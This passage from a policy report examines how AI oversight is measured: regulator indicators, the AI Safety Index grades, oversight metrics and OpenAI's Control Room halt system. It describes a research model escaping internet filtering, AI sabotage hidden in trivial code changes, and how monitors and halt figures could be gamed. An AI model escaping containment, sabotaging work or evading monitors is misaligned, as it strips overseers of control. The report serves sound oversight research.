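The AI Office held these dialogues for a year before it gained powers to back them up on 2 August 2026. If developers have given fuller and faster answers since then, the powers have probably made a difference, though the Hugging Face intrusion in July may also have made developers more cooperative.

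An overseer sometimes has a legal reason not to use a power. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's website. The procedural rules for evaluations and fines entered into force only on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The lack of a fine in the first few months is therefore weak evidence that the overseer is timid.

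The Commission's record with online platforms suggests that it can influence companies before it fines them. None of its early cases, against X and several other companies, led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms took the rules more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating. This is plausible, though Christoph gives no figures for how the platforms' behaviour changed.

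Smaller and more frequent acts therefore provide useful evidence about a power that an overseer has not used.

| Indicator | What a good result suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Requests issued | the overseer uses its basic powers | many requests may be routine |
| Complete answers received on time | developers take requests seriously | generous deadlines raise the share |
| Days from an access request to working access | developers do not obstruct testing | the overseer may ask only for models that are easy to share |
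| Binding commitments kept | dialogue leads to real changes | developers may promise what they had already planned |
| Orders carried out | the overseer can make a developer act | it may order only what the developer will accept |
| Orders upheld in court | its decisions survive a challenge | it may avoid difficult cases |

The Commission should have most of the dates for the first three. Under its procedural rules, it normally has five years to fine a developer for an offence, and that period restarts whenever it requests information or access to a model, invites the developer to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings. It therefore has a strong legal reason to record each of these acts, including the information requests it sent in August 2026. It could publish yearly totals without naming the companies.

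Suppose two overseers have never withdrawn a model. One has sent 40 requests for information and received 36 complete answers on time, and developers have kept all six of the commitments it made binding. The other has sent no requests. Deterrence could plausibly explain why the first has made no withdrawals, but there is no evidence of it for the second. Even the first has not shown that it could enforce a withdrawal against a company that resisted, because a developer has far less reason to resist answering a letter than taking its best model off the market.

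Court results would be better evidence of that, but they may take years, and the percentage of cases won can hide large cuts in fines. If the Court of Justice upholds a finding but cuts the fine from €300 million to €20 million, the Commission has won on the law but lost most of the deterrent. A useful record would count full victories, reductions and cancellations separately.

An overseer's internal files could distinguish deterrence from weakness more directly, because they would show how often staff recommended using a power and what their superiors decided. If staff made few recommendations because developers had already fixed the problems, the power is probably deterring developers. If staff recommended ten orders and superiors blocked nine for fear of a trade dispute, the power is not working as a deterrent. An overseer might not want to publish these files, but it could show them to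 a parliamentary committee or an auditor.

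## How is oversight inside AI companies measured?

Government overseers can act only on problems they know about, and the developer's own employees are usually best placed to notice those problems first. A company's internal oversight is hard to measure from outside because most of the evidence comes from documents the company chose to publish.

### Who oversees whom

Development teams build and train the models and make the first checks, for example by reviewing one another's code. Safety teams test the models, monitor them and recommend safeguards. Internal auditors, where a company has them, check whether both groups followed the rules. The board supervises the executives and can usually replace them.

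| Layer | What outsiders can usually see | What usually stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| Development teams | published research, job advertisements | how carefully staff review each change |
| Safety teams | system cards, safety research | warnings that managers rejected |
| Internal audit | at most, whether it exists | its findings and whether anyone acted on them |
| Board | its members and legal powers | what it knew before a release |

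A safety team adds much less protection if the people it checks can overrule it. The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found that oversight authority was unclear or weak at most of the leading companies. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Meta's safety framework gives the board no stated power over deployment decisions, and xAI's framework names no decision-maker. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer and has committed to outside checks on whether it follows its procedures.

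An override can be justified, since a safety team can be wrong and somebody has to make the final decision. It would be more useful to know how often OpenAI's leaders have overridden their safety team, and why.

### The AI Safety Index

The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from system cards, research papers, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the domains that matched their expertise. The experts include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi, who co-chairs the World Internet Conference's AI committee.

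| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
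| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The scores use the US grade-point scale, on which an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. One sentence in the index gives OpenAI a C+, but the summary table gives it a C. The C is consistent with the scale, because OpenAI's score is below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

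The experts chose their own weights for the indicators within each domain. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a C came from two Cs or from an A and an F.

Because the domains are weighted equally, information sharing also counts as much as governance. Companies get credit on one of the ten information-sharing indicators for completing the institute's own survey, and on another for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. Completing the survey is some evidence of openness, and endorsing the call is some evidence of a company's views, but neither shows that anyone inside the company could stop a training run.

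Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and neither did xAI, for the first time. Sixteen of the questions are about whistleblowing policies, and only three are about companies' internal use of new models. That is too little to judge internal oversight well, though this part of the index produced one of its most useful findings. Only OpenAI disclosed how its external testing relates to internal use, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad use by staff. During that period, OpenAI could not have known from external tests whether its own use of the model was safe.

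The institute cannot verify companies' claims, so it has to assume their official reports are true. The evidence also predates the Hugging Face intrusion in July. The reviewers had put OpenAI in the top group for risk assessment, largely for its broad range of tests and its work with external testers. A company can deserve that grade even if its agents can escape the environment where it tests them.

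### Scoring a policy and scoring whether a company follows it

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which severe risks it will look for and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one. Five of the nine companies in the index have a safety framework.

The French nonprofit SaferAI rates these documents in more detail. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), it used 65 criteria, giving 0% for a practice that the framework did not mention and 100% for exemplary implementation. In July 2025, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. SaferAI described none of them as better than "weak". It updated its ratings in July 2026, so these scores are no longer current.

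*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applied 65 weighted criteria to twelve developers. The criteria come from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and they cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. The study gives a score, supporting quotations and reasoning for each developer on each criterion. A company can therefore dispute a specific judgment, which it cannot do with the averaged grades in the index.

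Framework scores assess what companies promise, which can differ from what they do. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google scored comparatively low in 2025, despite some good safety research, because its policies contained few firm commitments. A company's practices can also fall short of its policies. Reviewers for the index found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with their policies. Meta's policy scored reasonably well for quality, but the company was enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), had already reported a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their actual practices.

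The index does not score compliance separately. Its current-harms domain comes closer to measuring what companies do than its frameworks domain does, and a company's scores on the two can differ widely. For example, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have no published framework, yet both scored better than Meta on current harms. But the current-harms domain mostly covers models' benchmark results and the harm products have done, so it cannot show whether a company kept a particular promise.

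A compliance score would need a list of promises, each marked as kept, broken or impossible to check. As with national scores, the assessor should report how many promises were impossible to check, rather than ignoring them or counting them as broken.

Companies can also improve their compliance scores by promising less. The 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development on their own if a model approached a dangerous threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as the erosion of a voluntary system before governments have built a durable replacement. One argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a careless one. But a company that drops a pledge can no longer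 break it, so its compliance score may rise while its policy score falls. Assessors need to publish both scores and list the commitments each company has removed.

Assessors also have to decide which document to score. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new legal requirements. It overlaps with the company's older Preparedness Framework, but the two may define catastrophic risk differently, and OpenAI says its internal practices sometimes go beyond the law. Scoring only one document could therefore miss some of OpenAI's commitments.

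### Metrics for everyday oversight

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for what happens inside a company while AI systems help build the next models. Ten of them relate to oversight capacity, the oversight achieved or the demand for oversight. The sensitivity column gives the researchers' estimate of how reluctant a company would be to share each result.

| Metric | What it shows about oversight | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
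|---|---|---|---|
| Staff views on how much AI helps them | capacity | high | low |
| Share of planted sabotage that monitors catch | capacity | low to moderate | low to moderate |
| Number, seniority and performance of researchers | capacity and oversight achieved | moderate to high | moderate to high |
| Time researchers spend on oversight | oversight achieved | moderate | low to moderate |
| Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | oversight achieved and demand | low to moderate | moderate to high |
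| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | oversight achieved and demand | low to moderate | high |
| Real attempts by AI systems to subvert research | demand | low to moderate | moderate to high |
| Actions AI systems may take without approval | demand | moderate to high | moderate to high |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | demand | high | low to moderate |
| Performance of AI, people and mixed teams | demand | moderate | low to moderate |

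The other four track automation and the pace of progress: AI performance on research tasks, gains in computing efficiency, how a company divides its computing among activities, and the share of research spending that goes to computing.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for four metrics: AI use in high-stakes decisions, subversion attempts, the division of computing, and computing's share of spending. Publishing the first could expose a company's strategy, and publishing the second could reveal specific weaknesses or damage confidence in its products. Defect rates, permission lists and staff performance data would probably also need some protection. A full permission list could help an attacker, but a summary, such as a statement that AI systems can't change production code on their own, might be harmless.

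The results that companies can most easily publish, such as staff opinions and experiments in artificial settings, generally reveal the least about daily oversight. Records of actual defects and subversion are more sensitive. Permission lists have the same weakness as safety frameworks, because managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. If AI systems take part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in their work increase, that is more worrying than either trend alone.

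### Why the same number of reviewers can mean less oversight

In early 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote that some of the strongest engineers he had met were "handing over almost all their coding to AI". AI generates half of new code at Google, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite. If the number of reviewers stays the same, the effect on their workload depends on the total amount of code.

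In a hypothetical example, a company has 100 reviewers who each spend 20 hours a week checking code changes. Its engineers make 4,000 changes a week, so each change gets 30 minutes of review on average. AI then starts making additional changes, while the engineers continue at the same rate.

| Share of changes written by AI | Changes per week | Review time per change |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,000 | 30 minutes |
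| 50% | 8,000 | 15 minutes |
| 90% | 40,000 | 3 minutes |

The company would need 1,000 reviewers to restore the original 30 minutes in the last row. Its headcount would not show this shortfall, because it stays at 100 throughout.

The workload depends on the total number of changes as well as the share written by AI. If the engineers handed most of their work to AI and wrote only 1,000 changes a week, a 90% share would mean 10,000 total changes and 12 minutes for each. A company that discloses the share should therefore disclose the total too.

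Average review time can also make oversight look worse than it is. With 40,000 changes, reviewers could spend 30 minutes on each of the 4,000 most important and leave the rest to automated checks. This might be sensible if the company can tell which changes matter. But an AI system trying to sabotage a project would be more likely to escape review if it hid the damage in a change that looked trivial. AI tools could help find the damage, but engineers who no longer write code may gradually lose the detailed knowledge needed to judge whether the tools are right.

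Comparing defect rates by length of review would show whether shorter reviews are good enough. If changes reviewed for three minutes cause serious faults no more often than those reviewed for 30, the company has probably lost little by shortening reviews. For a fair comparison, it would need to choose some changes at random for the longer review, because reviewers normally spend more time on difficult ones.

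### What companies disclose about their operations

OpenAI has disclosed more about its internal controls since the July intrusion. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% of the computing power it spends on running the monitored models, which is a measure of the resources put into oversight. In September, it also gave some evidence of what oversight finds, publishing six reports of concerning behaviour from the previous six months alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. OpenAI decides what to report, so six is a minimum. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published the same month, states that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). This standard doesn't measure oversight itself, but it would allow someone to count the runs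 that went ahead without the documents.

The most precise figure is OpenAI's 35-second limit for stopping a model. The limit appears in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of 18 November 2026 on safeguards in research, internal use and public release, and it made headlines, including 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). *Control Room*, OpenAI's description of the system behind the figure, states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

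凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how Control Room stops a training job. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests more output from the model, the software checks its permission and refuses. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions for a short time before checking them again. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests until Control Room is working again.

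By November the system covered all research jobs that used frontier models, and OpenAI was extending it to other research. The 35 seconds do not apply to ChatGPT, because products for the public have separate controls. The figure also covers only the model's output. A program that an agent has already started on another machine may keep running after the model stops, and stopping the model does not retrieve a password it has sent elsewhere.

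The most important omission is the time before the order. On 20 September, a research model with no permission to use the internet found a gap in the filtering and contacted an outside chatbot. The incident led OpenAI to pause its most advanced training, and it shows how long the time before an order can be. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the timings.

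| Stage | Time on 20 September | Part of the 35 seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| The monitoring system raises an alert | within 15 minutes | no |
| A person acknowledges it | 3 minutes | no |
| Someone decides to stop the run | unknown | no |
| The run stops | about 2.5 hours after the acknowledgement, by hand | only the time after the order |

The automatic shutdown failed. If Control Room had existed and the order had come as soon as the person acknowledged the alert, the response would have taken at most 18 minutes and 35 seconds instead of nearly three hours. But if staff spent most of the two and a half hours deciding what to do, a faster switch would have saved almost no time. It is unclear from TechSpot's account whether the delay came from making the decision or carrying it out.

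OpenAI now aims for its monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If an alert took the full 30 minutes and a shutdown order followed immediately, the 35 seconds needed to carry out the order would be about 2% of the total time. A fast off switch also would not have helped on 27 June, because on-call staff let the agents' cyber test continue.

The 35-second limit is still useful because it measures the last of the four steps in an intervention. Many institutions cannot carry out that step at all, and a company that could not stop its own jobs would gain little from better monitoring.

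### Who should check the figures

Companies would collect most of these measurements themselves, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation because they fear government intervention. Internal auditors already have access to the records and could check the figures continuously, but they work for the company's executives, and outsiders rarely see their findings.

External auditors would be more independent, at least if the company could not dismiss them for an unwelcome result. They could take the times of alerts, orders and shutdowns directly from the logs. Defects and subversion attempts require more judgment, so auditors would need to reassess a sample without seeing the company's verdicts. Chan and colleagues also suggest that companies hire outside organisations to collect some of the data, for example through staff surveys, using a common method. This kind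 of scrutiny is still rare. The reviewers for the 2026 index found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, and that payments from developers limited the independence of some external testers.

A government body is the better choice for the most sensitive data, especially if it can demand the records, as the EU AI Office can. It would still need staff who can interpret the logs.

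One reasonable objection is that some of the metrics are difficult to collect. Tracking defects means labelling which code came from AI and following it for months, and automated tracking of researchers' time raises privacy problems. But a company already has its permission settings, its headcount and the times at which jobs stop, so collecting these should take little work. Random sampling would reduce the work needed for the rest.

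The need for secrecy is a stronger reason not to publish results than not to let outsiders check them. An auditor can confirm that monitors caught a certain share of planted sabotage attempts without revealing which ones got through. Publishing only industry-wide totals hides each company's figures less well than it seems to, because there are so few frontier developers. If three companies report, each can subtract its own figure and learn the combined total for the other two.

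Gaming is harder to prevent, because companies define many of the terms. A company can count a reviewer's glance as a human review and classify an attempt at sabotage as a misunderstood instruction. The easiest way to game the halt figure would be to record the decision to halt later, which would keep the figure at 35 seconds however long the model had been running. An auditor could guard against this by measuring from the first forbidden action in the logs to the end of the last process the model started. The auditor would also need records of the alerts after which staff let a job continue, because those cases produce no halt time.

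## Have capacity measures predicted performance in other fields?

An auditor can confirm that a company's halt time or an agency's headcount is accurate, but even an accurate figure may not predict how well the institution will handle a real problem. AI oversight is too new to have much of a record for testing this. Public health, banking and workplace safety have longer records, and researchers in each field have compared a measure of capacity or oversight with the deaths, bank failures or injuries that followed.

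### Two scores for pandemic preparedness

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index came out in October 2019, just before COVID-19 began to spread. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed it with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It scores 195 countries from 0 to 100. The first edition used 140 questions in six categories: prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which covers conditions such as political stability and inequality. The average score was 40.2, and the United States came first with 83.5.

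The World Health Organization (WHO) has its own voluntary assessment, the Joint External Evaluation (JEE). A country assesses itself in 19 technical areas, and outside experts then review the results with it. The WHO designed the JEE to help each country track its own progress, but researchers often average the scores from all 19 areas to compare countries.

Like the AI readiness scores, both scores measure what a country has in place before an emergency, whereas the 7-1-7 target measures how quickly it responds to an actual outbreak. Although the GHS Index's defenders describe it as an inventory and not a forecast, a government that spends money on raising its score presumably expects to handle a pandemic better as a result. It is therefore fair to check whether countries with high scores did.

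### The first results

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) tested whether better-prepared countries detected COVID-19 sooner and had fewer deaths. The detection analysis covered the 26 countries outside China that had reported a case by 20 February 2020. With one outlier, Nepal, excluded, the likely volume of infected air travellers from China explained about 63% of the variation in how soon these countries found their first case. Adding the GHS Index explained very little more of it. The sample was small, with only two countries from the index's lowest tier, and nobody knows when the virus reached each country.

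By 1 July 2020, countries with higher scores tended to have more reported deaths per million people. The correlation was 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the JEE, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When Haider and colleagues adjusted for other differences between countries, including the share of people aged 65 or over, neither score had a significant association with deaths, even though the two scores correlated closely with each other (0.82).

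Many other researchers got similar results. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* describes the pandemic as the index's first real-life global test, which most published evaluations found it failed.

The results also depended on when researchers stopped counting deaths. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between the index and deaths per person was +0.52. By the end of 2020 it had disappeared, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, as one would expect if preparation helped. One possible reason is that the virus reached rich, well-connected countries first. The exact figures are uncertain with so few countries, but a researcher who stopped in mid-2020 would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who stopped a year later.

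### Uncounted deaths and older populations

Reported COVID-19 deaths make well-prepared countries look worse than they are. These countries have better laboratories and death registers, so they record more of the deaths that occur. They also tend to be richer and have older populations, and the disease is far more dangerous to old people.

Researchers can deal with the first problem by using excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes above the normal level. For the second, *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the same rate as Americans of that age. A result above 1 means that the country did worse than the United States would have done with the same population. The example below uses invented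 figures for two countries of 10 million people each.

| | Older, well-prepared country | Younger, poorly prepared country |
|---|---|---|
| Reported COVID-19 deaths | 16,000 | 2,000 |
| Excess deaths | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Deaths expected at American rates for each age | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| Excess deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.5 | 4 |

The well-prepared country did eight times worse than the other on reported deaths, equally badly on excess deaths, and eight times better on excess deaths adjusted for age.

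Ledesma and colleagues applied this method to 183 countries for 2020 and 2021. Before the age adjustment, the correlation between the GHS Index and excess deaths was +0.11, which could easily have arisen by chance. After the adjustment, it was −0.39. When they also adjusted for national income, a score five points higher went with an age-adjusted ratio 0.21 lower. At that rate, a score 20 points higher would go with a ratio 0.84 lower, which is almost half the worldwide average of 1.79.

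A correlation of −0.39 is moderate and means that the index accounts for about 15% of the variation in adjusted mortality between countries. In a random pair of countries, the one with the higher score would have had the lower adjusted mortality roughly 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) later separated the two corrections in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*. The table gives the difference in death rates associated with a 10% higher score among countries with the same income, 100 and 300 days into each country's epidemic.

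| Deaths counted | GHS Index, day 100 | GHS Index, day 300 | JEE, day 100 | JEE, day 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | +3% | +9% | +1% | +6% |
| Estimated total | −7% | −1% | −13% | −8% |
| Estimated total, adjusted for age | −16% | −10% | −19% | −15% |

For the GHS Index at day 300, each correction moves the result by about ten percentage points. All the figures in the first two rows are compatible with no association. In the last row, three of the four figures are statistically significant, and the one for the GHS Index at day 300 is borderline.

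The age correction is fairly uncontroversial, but the correction for uncounted deaths is much less secure. Many poorer countries have no reliable count of deaths from any cause, so researchers estimate them with statistical models. Both studies used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American research centre. When Ledesma and colleagues repeated the 2023 analysis with estimates from the WHO and from The Economist, the association with the GHS Index disappeared. In countries scoring below 40, IHME's estimates of excess deaths were generally two to three times the WHO's.

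Ledesma and colleagues point out that the WHO and Economist figures follow reported deaths more closely, and that countries with low scores fail to count many deaths. This is a good reason to be wary of those figures, but it does not prove that IHME's are right. IHME fills the gaps by predicting deaths from other facts about a country. If those facts are related to preparedness, its model could produce some of the association by itself. Three of the 2023 paper's eight authors also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index, though they reported the results that went against the index.

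### Preparedness, trust and wealth

The best-known negative result comes from *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, The Lancet, 2022). The study used IHME's estimates for 177 countries up to September 2021 and corrected for under-reporting. It adjusted the share of people infected for factors such as altitude, season and income, and the share of infected people who died for age, obesity, smoking, income and several other factors. Neither the GHS Index nor the JEE had a meaningful association with either adjusted rate.

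Trust was a much better predictor of infection rates, which were lower in countries where more people trusted the government or one another. Denmark is at about the 75th percentile for both kinds of trust. If the relationship is causal, raising trust in government to Denmark's level in every country below it would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13%, and doing the same for trust in other people would have reduced them by about 40%. Bollyky and colleagues suggest that trusting people are more willing to follow health guidance and get vaccinated. However, trust was not associated with the fatality rate. Countries where people distrust one another also tend to have more inequality and corruption, which could partly explain their higher infection rates.

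Corrections for age and under-reporting therefore explain why the 2023 result differs from the early studies, but not why it differs from the Lancet study. The choice of outcome may be part of the reason. If better-prepared countries had 5% fewer infections and 5% fewer deaths per infection, each difference might be too small to detect, but together they would reduce deaths by almost 10%. The Lancet study also adjusted for more factors, including some that a capable health system might improve, such as smoking rates. Nobody has yet varied these choices one at a time to find out which matters most.

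The GHS index may partly measure economic development. A newer study, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), used 59 countries with complete monthly death records, so it did not need a model to fill gaps. Countries with higher GHS scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But when advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately, the association was weaker and not statistically significant in most years. Advanced economies scored about ten points higher on average and also had fewer excess deaths.

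This result is not conclusive, because splitting 59 countries into two groups makes any real association harder to detect, and the sample contains few poor countries. The 2024 analysis by Ledesma and colleagues also divided countries by income, into four groups. In each group, a 10% higher GHS score was associated with a 9% to 22% lower age-adjusted death rate, though none of the four results was statistically significant on its own. Headley, Kim and Tozan (2025), whom Jang and colleagues cite, used a stronger design that compared changes over time in 191 countries. They concluded that progress in health security had made health systems more resilient, which is a different outcome from fewer deaths.

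The detailed results in the 2023 paper by Ledesma and colleagues also suggest that a country's general features mattered more than its preparations for a pandemic. Government effectiveness, a single item in the index's risk environment category, had a correlation of −0.60 with adjusted deaths, compared with −0.39 for the whole index. Risk environment was also the only category whose association with deaths held for all three sets of death estimates. The measure of whether a country had exercised its response plans had a correlation of only −0.12, and the measure of its emergency operations had a correlation close to zero. Similarly, Hanretty and Koop found that regulators' independence in practice depended more on the rule of law than on their own legal protection.

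The United States had the highest score in the index but ranked 41st of 57 high-income countries for adjusted deaths. Ledesma and colleagues blame differing state policies, early rules that delayed testing equipment, and mixed messages to the public. The country had plenty of capacity for the first two steps of an intervention, noticing and assessing the threat, but was much weaker at the last two, deciding and acting.

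### Bank supervision: a score and a sudden loss of staff

Banking has its own composite measure, based on the Basel Core Principles, which are international standards for how a country should supervise its banks. The principles cover areas such as the supervisor's powers, independence and methods. Assessors from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank grade how far a country complies with each one.

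*Basel Core Principles and bank soundness* (Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, 2011) compared these grades with the soundness of more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries. It measured soundness by the Z-score, which is the number of standard deviations a bank's return on assets would have to fall below its average to wipe out the bank's capital. A bank with an average return of 1%, capital equal to 8% of its assets and a standard deviation of 1.5% has a Z-score of (1 + 8) / 1.5 = 6. The study found no robust association between the Z-score and either overall compliance or compliance with any individual principle. Compliance also did not predict the soundness of the banking system as a whole.

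Demirgüç-Kunt, Detragiache and Tressel (2008) had earlier found one exception in *Banking on the Principles*. Banks received better financial strength ratings from Moody's in countries that complied with the principles on providing information, which require banks to keep adequate records and publish regular accounts. The results were broadly similar with Z-scores, and the paper advised countries to consider giving priority to these principles. The 2011 study did not confirm this, as it found no reliable link between any individual component and bank soundness.

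These results are weaker evidence against supervision than they might seem. Governments often reform supervision after a banking crisis, when their banks are still weak, which could hide any benefit from the reforms. A country can also satisfy an assessor with good laws and procedures that its supervisors seldom use. The grades may therefore measure supervision poorly, or they may measure it well and supervision may make little difference to bank risk.

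An unplanned loss of examiners in the United States helps separate these two explanations. In the 1980s, federal officials ordered the body that supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in one district to move from Little Rock to Dallas. According to Bank Director's *When all the examiners left*, 37 of the 48 employees in its supervision department left rather than move. Two field agents remained for almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles. The rules for thrifts had not changed and were the same as in other districts.

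Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, compared these thrifts with those in unaffected districts. The thrifts that had lost their examiners made riskier loans, grew faster, relied more on low-quality capital and became more likely to fail. Their failures also cost more, partly because supervisors took longer to close insolvent thrifts. In 1986, officials brought in 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks. The affected thrifts then stopped taking on additional risk, according to the 2017 version of the paper, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*.

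The main difficulty is that the district may have differed in other ways. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, a discussion of the paper, Manela (2018) notes that a bad economy can increase risk and reduce supervision at the same time. Here the staff left because of the move, which rules out one version of that problem, but Texas also had an oil boom and bust in those years. Kandrac and Schlusche checked similar institutions that had a different supervisor, and their 2018 draft reports none of those patterns there. This makes the local economy a much less likely explanation.

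The study is good evidence that losing most of a supervisor's staff can be disastrous. It gives little guidance on whether an agency with 48 staff would do better with 60, because the first few examiners may matter far more than the next dozen. The six-week visit is also hard to interpret, since the district was rebuilding its own staff around the same time.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* provides evidence from less extreme conditions. It compares American banks that received more attention from supervisors because they were among the largest in their district with similar banks in other districts. The banks with more supervision had less risky loans and less volatile results, without lower growth or profits. The extra attention was not random, so unmeasured differences between the banks could explain some of these findings.

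### Random safety inspections in California

Workplace safety has the strongest study design of the three fields. California's safety regulator chose some workplaces for inspection at random, which gave researchers something close to a clinical trial. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not chosen.

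Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or the firms' survival. Because the workplaces were chosen for inspection at random, the inspected firms are unlikely to have been safer or better managed to begin with.

The 9% is the effect of an actual visit. The other workplaces knew that an inspector might come, and some may have improved their safety for that reason. If so, the benefit of an inspection programme is larger than 9%. But the figure includes the effect of everything that followed a visit, including any fines and orders, so it does not show how much good an inspector without legal powers would do. It also comes from a single state, and employers may handle injury claims differently just after an inspection,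 which would affect the count.

### Composite scores, resources and inspections

The table sets the main results side by side.

| Measure | Type | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHS Index | composite score | 183 countries | correlation of −0.39 with age-adjusted excess deaths | vanishes with two other sets of death estimates |
| Basel compliance | composite score | over 3,000 banks in 86 countries | no robust association with soundness | reforms may follow crises |
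| Number of examiners | specific resource | thrifts in one district and in others | more risk, more failures and costlier ones after staff left | one extreme case |
| Supervisory attention | oversight carried out | large American banks and matched banks | less risk, no loss of growth or profit | attention not random |
| Safety inspections | oversight carried out | 409 inspected workplaces and 409 others | 9% fewer injuries | one state |

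Composite scores have the weakest record, partly because they are tested under the hardest conditions. Researchers comparing whole countries have to allow for differences in wealth, age, geography and politics, while Levine and colleagues could compare similar workplaces under one regulator. A study of inspections that compared injury rates in 86 countries might also have found no effect.

The studies also test different things. The work on the GHS Index and the Basel principles tests predictive validity, or whether higher scores go with better results later. The thrift and workplace studies show that supervision affects the firms that receive it, but they do not show that headcount or number of visits predicts which supervisors will perform best. An agency could double its inspections by halving the length of each visit, and the California study gives no evidence that the shorter visits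 would still reduce injuries by 9%.

Even so, the evidence gives some reason to prefer specific measures to composite scores. A sudden fall in examiners per thrift would have been a useful warning in Dallas. A composite score might have obscured that loss, because the district's unchanged laws, powers and procedures would have kept the average up.

### How far the results apply to AI

For AI oversight, the pandemic studies are most useful as a warning against directly comparing national readiness scores with the number of AI incidents recorded in each country. Countries with good reporting systems will record more of their incidents, just as well-equipped countries recorded more of their COVID-19 deaths. Countries with several frontier developers will also have more incidents to record, much as countries with older populations had more COVID-19 deaths. A simple comparison could easily make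 readiness look harmful, and researchers have no equivalent of excess deaths with which to correct it.

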